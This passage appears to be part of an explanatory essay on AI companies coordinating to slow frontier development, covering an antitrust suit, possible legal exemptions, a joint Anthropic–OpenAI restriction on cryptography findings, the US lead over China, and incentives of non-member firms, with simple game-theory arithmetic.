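On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

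The subscribers will probably struggle to prove their case. Similar behaviour doesn't by itself prove an agreement, and the three leaders who endorsed Amodei's idea the same day might have read his essay and agreed with it. The subscribers also need to show that they lost something, which is harder because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released stronger models that autumn. But companies have good reason to worry about such suits, because a successful plaintiff gets three times the damages. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, they would lose $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

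Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

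Guidance would probably be enough for talks about testing and incidents, which are mostly lawful already. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. But a favourable answer doesn't stop customers from suing, so it gives less protection to an agreement on speed. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which can protect competitors that cooperate under a government-approved plan. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Either route would put a public official in charge of the agreement, which addresses part of Karpf's complaint.

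### A narrower agreement on cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can coordinate on something smaller than a general slowdown. Both found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and told the US government. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team.

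The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Restricting access to a way to break encryption was easier to agree on than a general slowdown, because neither company would earn much by publishing it. Suppose the payoff from cheating is 3.2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. The weight a company must place on future payoffs to keep cooperating falls from 0.5 to (3.2 − 3)/(3.2 − 1), or about 0.09, so even an impatient company would cooperate. Such an agreement also poses less of an antitrust problem, since restricting access to a dangerous finding doesn't raise the price of a chatbot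 or delay a better one.

Coordination of this kind may still have drawbacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses and keeps quiet, people will have lost time they might have used to fix their systems.

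### How much delay the lead over China allows

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He argues that coordinated pacing would preserve the US lead, but the delay he hopes for would be hard to achieve without losing that lead.

In May he put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. If the lead is nine months, the middle of that range, and American companies slow to half their usual speed while Chinese ones don't slow at all, the gap closes by half a month every month and lasts 18 months. In that time American companies make nine months of progress, which puts them nine months behind where they would have been. Slowing down more gently makes the lead last longer, but if Chinese companies keep their usual pace, the total delay before they catch up still equals the lead.

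A delay of a year or two is therefore too long unless Chinese companies also slow down. If a shortage of chips cut their progress to three-quarters of its usual speed, the nine-month lead would last 36 months and allow 18 months of delay. This explains why Amodei supports combining export controls with pacing. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei wants Congress to pass, and agrees that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

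A slowdown in America might also slow Chinese companies directly, since they learn from American models through distillation. If they depend heavily on distillation, America's lead is safer than the calculation suggests, but the evidence on how much they depend on it is mixed.

The alternative is to ask China to slow down too. During a state visit in September, Trump and the Chinese government set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline is useful after an accident, but neither side can use it to check what the other is training. No outside evaluators are known to have employee-like access at a Chinese developer. Export controls also make a deal harder to reach, because Beijing has less reason to accept limits from a country that is already trying to hold it back.

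### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies leaves out some competitors outside China too. The five developers whose leaders signed the White House Accord used perhaps 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and newer companies such as Thinking Machines did not sign. Most of these are too far behind to take the lead during a six-week delay, but a year-long delay might give one of them enough time.

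Outsiders also give members less reason to stay in the agreement. If they took enough customers to reduce the reward for holding back from 3 to 2, members would need to place a weight of (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 on the future, instead of 0.5, to keep to the agreement. Some might then leave even though no other member had cheated. A law would cover every company that sells in the country, which is a good reason to prefer it to a private agreement.

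A successful agreement to slow down could benefit its members financially. A developer that replaces its best model every eight months instead of every four has twice as long to recover what it spent on each one. Customers would wait longer for better models and probably pay more for existing ones. The companies might therefore want to keep the slowdown after the danger had passed, and they would know far more than anyone else about whether it had passed.

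The agreement could reduce this problem by covering only training and the use of new models in AI research. Companies would still compete on price and on how well they served customers with their existing models. An outside body would need to decide when to end the limits, because the companies might be profiting from them.
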